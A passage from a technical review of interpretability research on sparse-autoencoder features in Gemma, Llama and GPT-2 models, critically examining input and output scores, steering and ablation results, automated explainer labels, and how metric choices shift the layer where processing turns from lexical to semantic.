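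The "primary" feature has a sensible effect on the output, but the effect is on words that follow "primary" and not on "primary" itself. An output score near zero means only that amplifying the feature doesn't promote the tokens on its list.

The output score is also higher for features that promote a single word. Suppose amplifying the month feature gave each of the twelve months a probability of 8%. Together, the months would have a probability of 96%, but the output score would be only 0.08 because the formula uses one token. A feature that promoted only "May" could score 0.96. Researchers who rely on the output score may therefore miss features that promote a group of related words, which are often the ones they would call semantic.

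### Filtering features by output score

To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts while steering with each feature and counted how many of the listed tokens appeared in each text. The average was 0.5–0.6 across all features and 1.1–1.4 across features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random did not produce a similar increase.

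Part of the gain comes from depth, since high output scores occur mostly in late layers. Using only late layers raised the average to about 0.8, and filtering within those layers raised it to the same 1.1–1.4. But the output score and the success measure use the same token list, so some agreement between them is almost guaranteed.

AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

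| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, in the new replication | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting the model for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly right relative to the scores AxBench reported. But the improvement over their own unfiltered replication is 1.9-fold in layer 20 and only 1.2-fold in layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose features it rejects, so the filtered average may cover easier concepts than the averages for other methods.

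Other researchers have also found that filtering helps. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 dictionaries on three models and found that selecting features by output score raised the steering score to 1.7 to 1.8 times the unfiltered score. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that selecting features by their logits was 28% more precise than selecting by their activation on keywords. According to the abstract of *Steering LLMs?* (2026), well-selected and well-labelled features perform on a par with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

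Wang and colleagues got still better results with a measure that doesn't use a token list. They amplify a feature and record the change in the average log-probability of the model's $k$ most likely tokens. This measure can pick up a feature like "primary", whose effect falls on unlisted tokens. It raised the steering score from 0.233 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.255 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. However, they tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best, which may have given their measure an advantage. The measure also doesn't show which tokens a feature promotes, so it can't help decide whether the effect is lexical or semantic.

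### Why high scores rarely occur together

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Most had at least one score near zero, and few scored high on both. The shared token list would produce much of this pattern even if features did not specialise in either reading or writing.

A feature that fires on every "New" and promotes "York" gets a high input score and a low output score if its list contains forms of "New", like the "primary" feature. If its list contains "York" instead, the scores are reversed. A feature gets two high scores only if its list covers both the tokens it fires on and the tokens it promotes, which usually differ because a word seldom follows itself.

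The few features with two high scores fit this explanation. One in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Its list consists almost entirely of forms of "contact" in various languages, but it also includes "lenses", which is the word the amplified feature produces. Another has forms of "mission" at the top of its list and produces "statement". Arad and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a measure of how often two words occur together. When a feature had an input score of at least 0.1, the generated words tended to be ones that often occur with its top listed token, whatever its output score.

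The input score therefore depends both on whether a feature detects particular tokens and on whether the logit lens can recover those tokens from its decoder vector. Bricken and colleagues' feature for "pone", which raises the probability of a full stop, would get an input score of 0 if its list contained only punctuation or were unreadable, even though it would still be a perfect token detector.

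The limit of 20 tokens also causes a problem for features that fire on several words. If the month feature's list were filled by five month names in four forms each, the other seven months would count as misses. If all months were equally common, the input score would be about 0.42. The two bank features, by contrast, could both score 1, because the score does not depend on context.

It would be better to measure what a feature fires on separately from what it does to the output. Token entropy already describes what it fires on without using the decoder. To measure its effect on the output, researchers could amplify the feature on several prompts and list the tokens whose probabilities rise most, instead of checking tokens chosen in advance.

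### Tied embeddings

Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a feature that writes a vector close to a token's embedding will have that token on its list. In a model with separate matrices, the same feature could have an uninterpretable list and an input score of 0.

This weakens one of the arguments for the scores. The logit lens often fails in early layers, so Arad and colleagues cite features in layers 0 and 1 with high input scores as evidence that it works there. One of them fires on the "in" at the end of "elastin" and "fibrillin". Its logit lens list includes "inning", "inb" and "IN", and its input score is 0.889. But tying alone could explain why the lens finds such tokens, so the match doesn't show that the feature promotes them.

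No published study appears to have computed either score on an untied model. Wang and colleagues' third model, Qwen 2.5 3B, is also tied, and they didn't compute input scores.

Some evidence suggests that the output score may carry over. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared how readable a concept is through the logit lens with how well steering works. Above a minimum level of readability, the two had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, including an untied 8-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the study used steering vectors for whole concepts rather than dictionary features.

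Anyone who tries this on Llama should also check the lengths of the decoder vectors. They are all 1 in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, but *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 in a LlamaScope dictionary. With that range, the same increase in activation would add a vector about 2.5 times as long for some features as for others.

### Removing single-token features

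Amplifying a feature can produce effects that it never has in ordinary text. Cho and colleagues instead removed single-token features from texts where they fire. They selected the features with their decoder detector, which finds decoder vectors close to one token's embedding.

They subtracted a feature's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the model's activation at every position where the feature was active, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how much the logit of the feature's token changed. They did this on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens. For comparison, they removed other features from the same dictionary whose typical activation was within a factor of two of the original feature's.

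A layer condition is one layer of one model with one kind of dictionary. In 178 of 208 layer conditions, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls, after correction for multiple tests. BatchTopK, in the table, is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of positions instead of at each position.

| Model | Dictionaries | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit |
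|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 |

Cho and colleagues call the features causally necessary, which seems too strong for most of these models. A change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2%. The effect is consistent, but in every model except Llama it is large for only a minority of features. In Llama, the median change lowers the odds by about 31%.

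The controls had almost no effect, with median changes between 0 and −0.0012. This may be partly because the researchers measured the controls at the positions where the single-token feature fires. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the controls were active at those positions.

A stricter comparison used controls whose decoder vectors were as close as possible to the same token's embedding. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. But in layer 1 of Llama, the average change was −1.91 for single-token features and −1.32 for these controls, so much of the effect there doesn't depend on the feature being single-token.

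The logit is for the next token, so the test measures a feature's contribution to a real prediction when the feature fires just before "bank". If the feature fires on "bank" itself, the test measures how strongly the model expects a second "bank" straight after the first, which has little to do with how the model normally uses the word. The decoder detector can select both kinds of feature.

### Direct and downstream effects

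In the Gemma models, the direct effect on the token's logit grew with depth. Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens to see how much each removal disturbed the token's score in later layers. This downstream disruption was greatest for early features:

| Model and dictionaries | Change in logit, first quarter of layers | Change in logit, last quarter | Downstream disruption, first quarter | Downstream disruption, last quarter |
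|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |

The downstream figures appear to be totals over all later layers, and early features have more layers after them. In a model with 26 layers, the first six have 22.5 later layers on average and the last six have 2.5. If every removal disturbed each later layer equally, the early total would be nine times the late one. The ratios in the table range from 4 to 16, and only one of the four clearly exceeds what the number of layers alone would produce. An average per later layer would show whether early features are more disruptive.

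The evidence that the direct effect grows with depth is stronger, but the pattern doesn't hold in every model. Gemma 2 9B shows it overall, with a correlation of 0.81 between depth and effect size, although its first two layers have larger effects than the fifteen after them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern is nearly reversed, with an average change of −1.83 in layer 1, between −0.8 and −1.0 in layers 13 to 18, and −0.11 in layer 30.

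Untied embeddings may explain the difference. The detector selects Llama features by their similarity to a token's input embedding, so the late features it finds may not align with that token's unembedding row. An early feature can still affect the logit because later layers can use its information. Gemma ties its embeddings, so a late feature that aligns with a token's embedding also aligns with its unembedding row and directly raises the token's logit.

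The same problem affects the claim that LlamaScope features are redundant. Cho and colleagues base it on the token's logit-lens rank in the feature's own layer. That rank stays within twice its original value for 96–98% of features, compared with 62–71% in Gemma 2. If the token is already unreadable through the lens, its rank might go from 40,000 to 60,000 and still count as recovered. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 3 1B has tied embeddings and reaches 91% with Gemma Scope.

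The size of the effect also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the average change shrank from −0.152 to −0.036 as the number of active features in TopK dictionaries rose from 25 to 100. It stayed near −0.04 in JumpReLU dictionaries at all sparsity levels.

### Reading and writing as a separate axis

Features that are equally lexical by activation can affect the output differently depending on their layer. The "primary" feature in layer 8 and the "contact" feature in layer 18 both peak on forms of one word in over 80% of texts. Amplifying the first barely changes the probability of any token on its list, while amplifying the second makes "lenses" much more likely. The Gemma ablations suggest this difference is common, although those features were selected by their weights and may not all activate on the token they point at.

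Whether a feature mainly reads or writes is also independent of how many words it covers. Arad and colleagues list features for all four combinations:

| | Forms of one word | Several words |
|---|---|---|
| High input score | "primary" (layer 8) | pronouns such as "he" and "she" (layer 0) |
| Input score near 0, higher output score | "profile" (layer 19) | "crime", "corruption", "violence" and "fraud" (layer 19) |

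What activates a feature is a poor guide to how it affects the output. For each of 90 dictionaries, Wang and colleagues measured how well a language model could predict the activations from short descriptions and how well the dictionary's features steered. The rank correlation between the two measures was only about 0.30.

A single feature can be lexical in what activates it and semantic in its effect on the output. The "primary" feature fires on forms of one word, but when it was applied at a moderate strength, the model continued "She saw a" into a sentence about a teacher that didn't contain the word "primary".

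## Labels written by an automated explainer, from inputs or from outputs

Many researchers classify a feature as lexical or semantic by reading a one-sentence description written by a language model, called the explainer, rather than by computing any of the scores described so far. For example, "the word 'primary'" sounds lexical, while "references to schools and education" sounds semantic. The explainer's description depends partly on the feature, but also on the examples and prompt it is given and the test the description has to pass.

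### How a feature gets its description

The usual pipeline goes back to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. It has four steps:

1. Run text through the model and record where the feature fires. Neuronpedia uses about 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens.
2. Select a few texts, mostly those with the highest activations. Neuronpedia's descriptions come from the top five.
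3. Show these to the explainer, with an activation value next to each token, and ask for a short description.
4. Score the description by checking whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature fires.

Sorting the descriptions into lexical and semantic ones is a further step, which a person or another language model carries out.

With only five texts, chance can decide the label. Suppose 80% of the occurrences of "bank" in a corpus have the financial sense. The every-bank feature responds equally to all of them, but there is a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that its five examples will all be financial. The explainer may then reasonably write "financial institutions", since no example contradicts it. Some pipelines add examples with weaker activations, which helps when a feature's weak activations differ from its strong ones. It doesn't help here, because the every-bank feature fires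 equally strongly for both senses.

Ranking whole passages by their average activation pushes the label further towards a topic. A passage that contains "bank" eight times gets a high average and is much more likely to be about finance than rivers. All the top passages would then share a subject that the feature doesn't respond to.

The prompt can also favour one kind of answer. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the explainer must find a "cohesive theme or concept" in a list of tokens, ignoring noise and mixed languages. These instructions probably make it less likely to answer that the tokens are all spellings of one word. A second prompt in the same study includes a worked example about present-tense verbs ending in "ing", which probably makes descriptions of word form more likely. The instruction in *Beyond Token Scale* not to look for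 a trigger token probably makes such descriptions less likely.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

Researchers mostly use three methods to score a description, and they differ in how precisely the description has to locate the activation.

- In detection, the scoring model reads the description and several whole texts, and decides which of the texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires.
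- In simulation, it predicts an activation for every token, and the score is usually based on the correlation with the real activations.

Detection is the most lenient towards topic labels. The interpretability score in *Beyond Token Scale* is of this type. For each feature, a judge compares the description with four texts that activate the feature and four that don't. If $r^+$ is the share of active texts that the judge matches to the description and $r^-$ is the share of inactive texts that it rejects, the score is their harmonic mean:

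$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

The description "finance" matches all four active texts for the financial-bank feature. If 2% of texts in the corpus are about finance and the four inactive texts are a random sample, there is a 92% chance that none of them is about finance. In that case the judge rejects all four, and "finance" gets a perfect score of 1, just as "the word 'bank' in its financial sense" would.

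One inactive text about finance that doesn't mention a bank would lower the score for "finance" to 0.86, and four would lower it to 0. The inactive texts therefore need to resemble the active ones, or the score won't distinguish a topic from a word that often appears in it. Fuzzing makes this difference easier to detect, because if the marks in a financial text are on "loan" instead of "bank", the scoring model can't use the description "finance" to identify them as wrong.

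A high explainer score is also limited evidence that the model has learned anything, because Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models get similar scores.

### Describing a feature from its inputs or its outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that descriptions based only on activating texts leave out half of what a feature does. They compare three sources of evidence, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer:

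- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly, as in the pipeline above.
- VocabProj uses the logit lens. It gives the explainer the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange sets the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each. It gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most.

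For TokenChange, the score of token $t$ is the average change in its logit $z_t$ over all $N$ positions in the prompts, when the researchers fix the feature's activation at $m$:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(z_t^{(f_i = m)}(n) - z_t(n)\Big)$$

Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the contribution of later layers, but it requires running the model. The researchers estimate that describing every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B with MaxAct takes about 140 times as much computation as with VocabProj and about 390 times as much as with TokenChange.

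They test each description in two ways. In the input-based evaluation, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's highest activation in each sentence is higher, on average, for the five meant to activate it. If the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences, the description fails, so the pass rate for bad descriptions can be well below 50%.

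In the output-based evaluation, the model continues three open prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers raise or lower the feature's activation to four different values, which gives 12 short texts. The researchers produce two more sets of 12 with randomly chosen features, and a language model picks the set that best fits the description. Guessing would give a pass rate of 33%.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that pass. The margins of error are about 2 to 3 percentage points.

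| Evidence | Gemma 2 2B residual stream, input | Output | Gemma 2 2B MLP, input | Output | Llama 3.1 8B residual stream, input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
| All evidence in one prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
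| The three descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that, for all models and feature types, MaxAct does better on the input-based evaluation, while VocabProj and TokenChange do better on the output-based one. The input-based result holds throughout the table, but the output-based result doesn't hold for the residual stream of Llama 3.1, where MaxAct scores almost 8 points higher than VocabProj and is level with TokenChange. MaxAct is also slightly ahead of both on outputs in GPT-2's residual stream, although the differences are within the margin of error.

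The case for combining the sources is stronger. Adding the VocabProj tokens to the activating texts raises the input pass rate from 56.6% to 66.9% in Gemma 2's residual stream and from 44.4% to 59.6% in GPT-2's. These tokens come from the output side, but both models have tied embeddings, and the list often includes the tokens that the feature fires on. A likely explanation for the improvement is that descriptions written from texts alone tend to leave out these trigger words, and the list supplies them.

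The reliability of output-based descriptions also changes with depth. VocabProj does worse on outputs in early layers and gradually improves in later ones, as the logit lens does. Researchers who sort features by these descriptions will probably make more mistakes in early layers, and those mistakes could look like a difference between early and late features.

### What the input-based evaluation lets through

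The instructions for the input-based evaluation make it easy for an over-broad description to pass. Gemini has to use the description's words in the activating sentences and make the other five sentences unrelated to it. The activating sentences therefore only have to activate the feature more than unrelated text does.

For instance, the every-bank feature might be described as "financial transactions". Suppose each of the five sentences about financial transactions has a 20% chance of containing "bank". There is then a 67% chance that at least one does, which is enough for the description to pass if none of the unrelated sentences contain the word. It would pass even though the feature doesn't fire on most financial text and also fires on river banks.

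Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly suggest that a description written from all the evidence at once does well on inputs because it is longer and more informative, and so more likely to include at least one activating token. They also acknowledge that a pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify how features behave. A better test for sorting features as lexical or semantic would include sentences about the topic that don't use the word, and sentences that use the word but are about something else.

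### One feature, two labels

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model writes about war. They infer from these inputs and outputs that the feature promotes war in phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

A researcher would classify the feature as business from the input-based description alone, and as armed conflict from the output-based description alone. Both labels sound semantic and are misleading. If the promoted tokens are mostly forms of "war", we could also call the feature lexical, because it completes a fixed phrase, as the "contact" feature does with "lenses". An accurate description needs more than a one-word class because it has to mention the context, the promoted word and the relation between them.

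To see how common such differences are, the researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma 2 features whose descriptions had passed both evaluations.

| Relation | Share | MaxAct description, shortened | VocabProj description, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, particularly horror and drama | Dramatic, horror and suspenseful narratives |
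| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

"Composition" means that the descriptions cover different aspects of the feature that make sense together, as in the war example. "Abstraction" means that the output tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts.

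The researchers say that output-based descriptions are often abstractions of input-based ones. They found this for 23 of 100 features, which is compatible with a rate of about 16% to 32% in the population they sampled. Their printed example isn't very convincing either, since the output-based description, birdwatching, seems narrower than the input-based one, bird species and wildlife.

A feature moves from lexical to semantic only if its input-based description is about a word and its output-based description is about a meaning. The study didn't count these features, and the 23% figure doesn't measure their share. The bird feature, for example, would count as semantic either way, because both of its descriptions are about a topic.

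The two descriptions also come from different prompts. For MaxAct, the explainer receives tokens in context, while for VocabProj it receives a bare list and instructions to find a theme. Some of the added abstraction could therefore come from the instructions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried several prompts for VocabProj and saw no significant improvement in the scores, but prompts with the same pass rate can still produce descriptions that differ in abstraction. Giving the explainer the same instructions for both kinds of evidence would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the evidence.

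### Features without activating texts

MaxAct can't describe a feature that never fires in the sample. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features are "dead" in this sense. A count of lexical and semantic labels either omits these features or includes them in the denominator as unlabeled.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 of these features. For each one, they generated 150 sentences from its output-based descriptions and about 1,450 sequences from the tokens themselves. Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the MLP features. One revived feature, described as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics", activated on a line about player choices in branching stories.

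For 73% of the revived features, the start-of-text marker and one other token were enough to activate the feature. These features would pass the isolated-token test, so the features that MaxAct skips may include many that don't need context. This evidence is only suggestive, because each feature had over a thousand chances to fire and any activation counted.

### What explainers call single-token features

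Single-token features are useful for checking explainers, because an accurate label should name the token. Cho and colleagues counted how many of the Neuronpedia descriptions of their GPT-2 features contained the feature's top token. The rate was 64% for the 364 single-token features and 8% for the others.

The match rate rises from 41% under the loosest definition to 81% under the strictest, so the explainer is more likely to name a word when the feature responds more exclusively to it. For the 216 features that pass the main test but fail the strictest one, we calculate a match rate of about 52% from the published counts.

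Requiring a complete word makes little difference. The 3,863 features this removes, which fire on fragments, punctuation and similar tokens, match about 61% of the time. That figure may be too high. If the check accepts the token anywhere in the description, short tokens will match by accident, because "in" also occurs inside "meaning" and most sentences end with a full stop.

Cho and colleagues don't report the descriptions of the remaining 36% (about 131 features), but some of their other examples suggest several possibilities.

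A description can fail to match a feature's top token because it uses a different form of the word. The top token of one GPT-2 feature is "commenting", and the feature also fires on "comment", "comments" and "commented". A label such as "forms of the word 'comment'" would be accurate and clearly lexical, but it would count as a mismatch because it doesn't contain "commenting".

The explainer can also replace the token with a category. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues found a feature for "operatorname", a command for typesetting the names of mathematical functions. Neuronpedia labels it "mathematical operators and functions". In a different dictionary for the same layer, a feature for the same token is labeled "the string operatorname". A researcher who sorted by label would call the first feature semantic and the second lexical.

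The label may also name a neighbouring word. A feature for "al" in layer 22 is labelled "the word et", while its counterpart in the other dictionary is labelled "et al. citation abbreviation". The first label might still be right, because Cho and colleagues found these features by their decoder vectors. The feature could fire on "et" and promote "al", in which case the label correctly describes its input and the detector its output.

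These examples come from a different model and a different detector, so we can't use them to infer how the 36% divide up. Sorting by label would move about 131 of the 364 features into the semantic class if all the mismatches are categories, but very few if they are mostly other forms of the same word. With so few features, someone could settle this by reading the descriptions.

The reverse inference, from a label that contains the token to a single-token feature, is much weaker. If the 8% holds across all 12 layers, about 23,600 other features have a label that contains their top token, compared with 233 single-token features, so only about 1% of the features with such a label would meet Cho and colleagues' definition. Many of the rest may still be lexical in a looser sense.

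Labels can also make lexical features look semantically related. Cho and colleagues report that 24% of the single-token features in GPT-2 have a counterpart in Gemma 2 with a similar description, which they call semantic correspondence. They compared sentence embeddings of the descriptions, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. The rate was highest for proper nouns, at 33%. But "references to the name Scott" and "references to the name Matt" have almost the same wording, so their similarity may well exceed the threshold even though the features respond to different names.

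### A rubric for surface rules and concepts

A researcher can give a judge the examples instead of a label, along with an explicit rule such as the six-of-ten rule in *Beyond Token Scale*, which treats names as surface patterns. The ten examples come from different documents, so one repetitive document cannot decide the result.

The study applied the rule to 1,000 randomly chosen features from each dictionary. The dictionaries were all trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B. In an ordinary token-level BatchTopK dictionary, 17.2% of features passed, compared with 34.8% in the dictionary that reconstructs the average activation of a whole stretch of text. Sampling error is about 2 or 3 points for each figure, too small to explain the difference.

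Both dictionaries used the same model, layer, training text, number of features and average number of active features. The share of semantic features doubled when the researchers changed what the dictionary had to reconstruct. A figure of 17.2% semantic doesn't mean the other 82.8% are lexical, because the denominator includes every sampled feature, even those with no clear pattern.

Such a rule has two thresholds that can change a feature's class, the number of examples a surface rule must cover to count as sufficient and the number a concept must cover. Suppose we start with eight for the surface rule and six for the concept, then change one at a time. The following features are invented.

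| Ten examples of the feature | Surface 8, concept 6 | Surface 10, concept 6 | Surface 8, concept 8 | Surface 8, concept 6, names not surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contain "bank" and are about finance | Lexical | Lexical | Lexical | Lexical |
| All are about debt, and nine contain "owed" | Lexical | Semantic | Lexical | Lexical |
| All contain the name of a different French city | Lexical | Lexical | Lexical | Semantic |
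| Six are about law, and no word recurs | Semantic | Semantic | Neither | Semantic |

Only the first feature keeps its class under all four versions, and the rule arguably gets that class wrong if this is the financial-bank feature. The city feature's class depends heavily on the treatment of names. City names, like month names, share a meaning but not a spelling.

With ten examples, a feature's label also depends heavily on chance. If a concept fits half of a feature's strong activations, it will fit at least six of ten random ones 38% of the time, and at least eight 5% of the time. If it fits 70% of them, those probabilities rise to 85% and 38%. A census of many features averages out some of this noise, but the label of any one feature near the cut-off is unreliable.

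Active examples alone also can't show that a surface rule is sufficient. "Starts with a capital letter" fits every active example of the month feature, but most capitalized words don't activate it. To reject this rule, the judge needs examples of capitalized words that don't activate the feature.

### Do explainers turn words into topics?

A common complaint is that explainers label a token-level pattern with the subject of the whole text. The "operatorname" label is an example, and so is the Pythia feature that fires on "Development" but is described as being about economic concepts and business. We have found no count of how often this happens, but some experiments show how much a topic and its trigger words can differ.

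*Beyond Token Scale* provides a good test using five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which a writer abandons a plan and tries another. For each kind, the researchers selected the feature in each dictionary that best identified passages containing it. They fixed the feature and its detection threshold, then rewrote the passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the reasoning.

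After the rewrite, the backtracking features from the two token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5% of the passages, while the feature from the dictionary trained on average activations detected 66%. An explainer given the original passages could easily have labeled all three features "backtracking", which would have been far too broad for the two token-level features. The researchers chose these features by their activations, so the experiment doesn't show that an explainer made this mistake.

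Over-broad descriptions also cause problems on the output side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that neurons did not causally influence the concepts in their GPT-4 descriptions. They also cite Paulo and colleagues, who found that several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score.

### Agreement between explainers and with people

If descriptions are used as data, two runs of the pipeline should at least put a feature in the same class. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new MaxAct descriptions for 1,080 features and compared them with Neuronpedia's. They conclude that the descriptions match, based on pass rates of 48% and 46% on the input-based evaluation.

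Similar averages don't show that the two descriptions of each feature agree. If the two sets passed independently, both descriptions would pass for only 22% of features. Both sets also came from the same explainer and nearly the same procedure, so comparing them can't show how much the results depend on the choice of explainer. The choice of text also matters. The researchers cite work from 2021 in which different datasets led to inconsistent descriptions.

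The researchers checked their evaluations against human judgments. Three graduate students repeated the output-based evaluation on 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the language model in their place. Six students rated how well descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features fitted the features' inputs and outputs. MaxAct scored higher than VocabProj on inputs but lower on outputs, and the combined description scored highest on both. The researchers note that the input ratings may favour MaxAct, because the students compared its descriptions with the same texts the explainer had used.

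These checks support the judgment that a description fits a feature, but they don't show that people would agree on whether the feature is lexical or semantic. Testing that requires several people to sort the same features under a written definition. Cohen's kappa summarizes the result better than percentage agreement because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. If 17.2% of features are semantic, as in the BatchTopK census, two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree on about 72% of features. Agreement on 90% would then give a kappa of only about 0.65.

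## From feature scores to a boundary layer: how the metric moves it

Each metric so far scores one feature at a time. To find the layer where a model passes from mostly lexical to mostly semantic processing, a researcher has to decide which scores count as lexical and how to reduce the thousands of scores in each layer to a single boundary. Either decision can move the boundary across most of the model, even though the features stay the same.

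### An invented example

Suppose a model has only four kinds of feature, which behave like the every-bank, month, financial-bank and debt features. The percentages below are invented. Layer 0 means the output of the first layer, so context can already have a small effect there.

| Layer | Every-bank kind: one token, context-free | Month kind: many tokens, context-free | Financial-bank kind: one token, context-dependent | Debt kind: many tokens, context-dependent |
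|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 25% | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 55% |

There are at least three reasonable ways to decide which features are lexical:

- Count every feature that fires on one token, which means the every-bank and financial-bank kinds.
- Count every feature whose activation the current token alone determines, which means the every-bank and month kinds.
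- Count everything except the debt kind, on the grounds that only a feature with many tokens and a dependence on context is clearly semantic.

At layer 3, these definitions give lexical shares of 25 + 20 = 45%, 25 + 45 = 70% and 100 − 10 = 90%.

| What counts as lexical | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on one token | 64% | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| The token alone determines it | 95% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
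| Everything except the debt kind | 99% | 90% | 70% | 45% |

Now let the boundary be the point where the lexical share falls to 50%, and assume that shares change at a constant rate between measured layers. If the share is $s_1$ at layer $\ell_1$, just before the crossing, and $s_2$ at layer $\ell_2$, just after it, the boundary is at

$$\ell_{50} = \ell_1 + (\ell_2 - \ell_1)\,\frac{s_1 - 50}{s_1 - s_2}$$

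For the three definitions, in the order of the table, this gives

$$0 + 3 \times \frac{64-50}{64-45} \approx 2.2, \qquad 3 + 3 \times \frac{70-50}{70-40} = 5.0, \qquad 6 + 3 \times \frac{70-50}{70-45} = 8.4$$

Three researchers could therefore agree about every feature and still report boundaries near layers 2, 5 and 8. A strict single-token test, which counts only features that fire on every occurrence of "bank", would put the boundary at 0.9.

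A definition of "lexical" that includes more kinds of feature can move the boundary later but not earlier. The one-token and token-determined definitions each include a kind of feature that the other excludes, so which boundary comes first depends on which kind is more common in the model's early layers. Here the month kind is more common than the financial-bank kind, so the one-token boundary comes first.

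### Other rules for placing the boundary

The 50% level is one possible rule. Others are the steepest fall in the lexical share and a 30% cut-off, which could mean either that the lexical share has fallen to 30% or that the semantic share has reached 30%.

| What counts as lexical | Lexical share falls to 50% | Steepest fall | Lexical share falls to 30% | Semantic share reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
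| Fires on one token | 2.2 | Layers 0–3 | 9.0 | Before layer 0 |
| The token alone determines it | 5.0 | Layers 3–6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Everything except the debt kind | 8.4 | Layers 6–9 | Not by layer 9 | 6.0 |

With the one-token definition, the choice of rule moves the boundary from the start of the model to layer 9. Some combinations have no boundary within the measured layers.

A researcher with a continuous score can skip the classification and plot the median score of each layer. Suppose the score is the share of a feature's variance that remains once the token is known, and that it is 0 for both context-free kinds, 0.4 for the financial-bank kind and 0.9 for the debt kind. The median stays at 0 until layer 5.0, where it jumps to 0.4, and it stays there until it jumps to 0.9 at layer 8.4, even though the share of debt-like features more than doubles between the jumps. Raising the cut-off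 from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the boundary from layer 5.0 to 8.4 if the researcher uses the median, and from 4.8 to 7.6 if they use the mean.

These calculations count each feature once, however often it fires. Debt-like features make up 10% of the features at layer 3, but if they fire ten times as often as the others, they account for 53% of the activations. Weighting by activations would then move the latest of the three boundaries from layer 8.4 to layer 2.8. The two methods can give different boundaries because the mix of features active while the model processes a typical text can differ from the mix in the dictionary.

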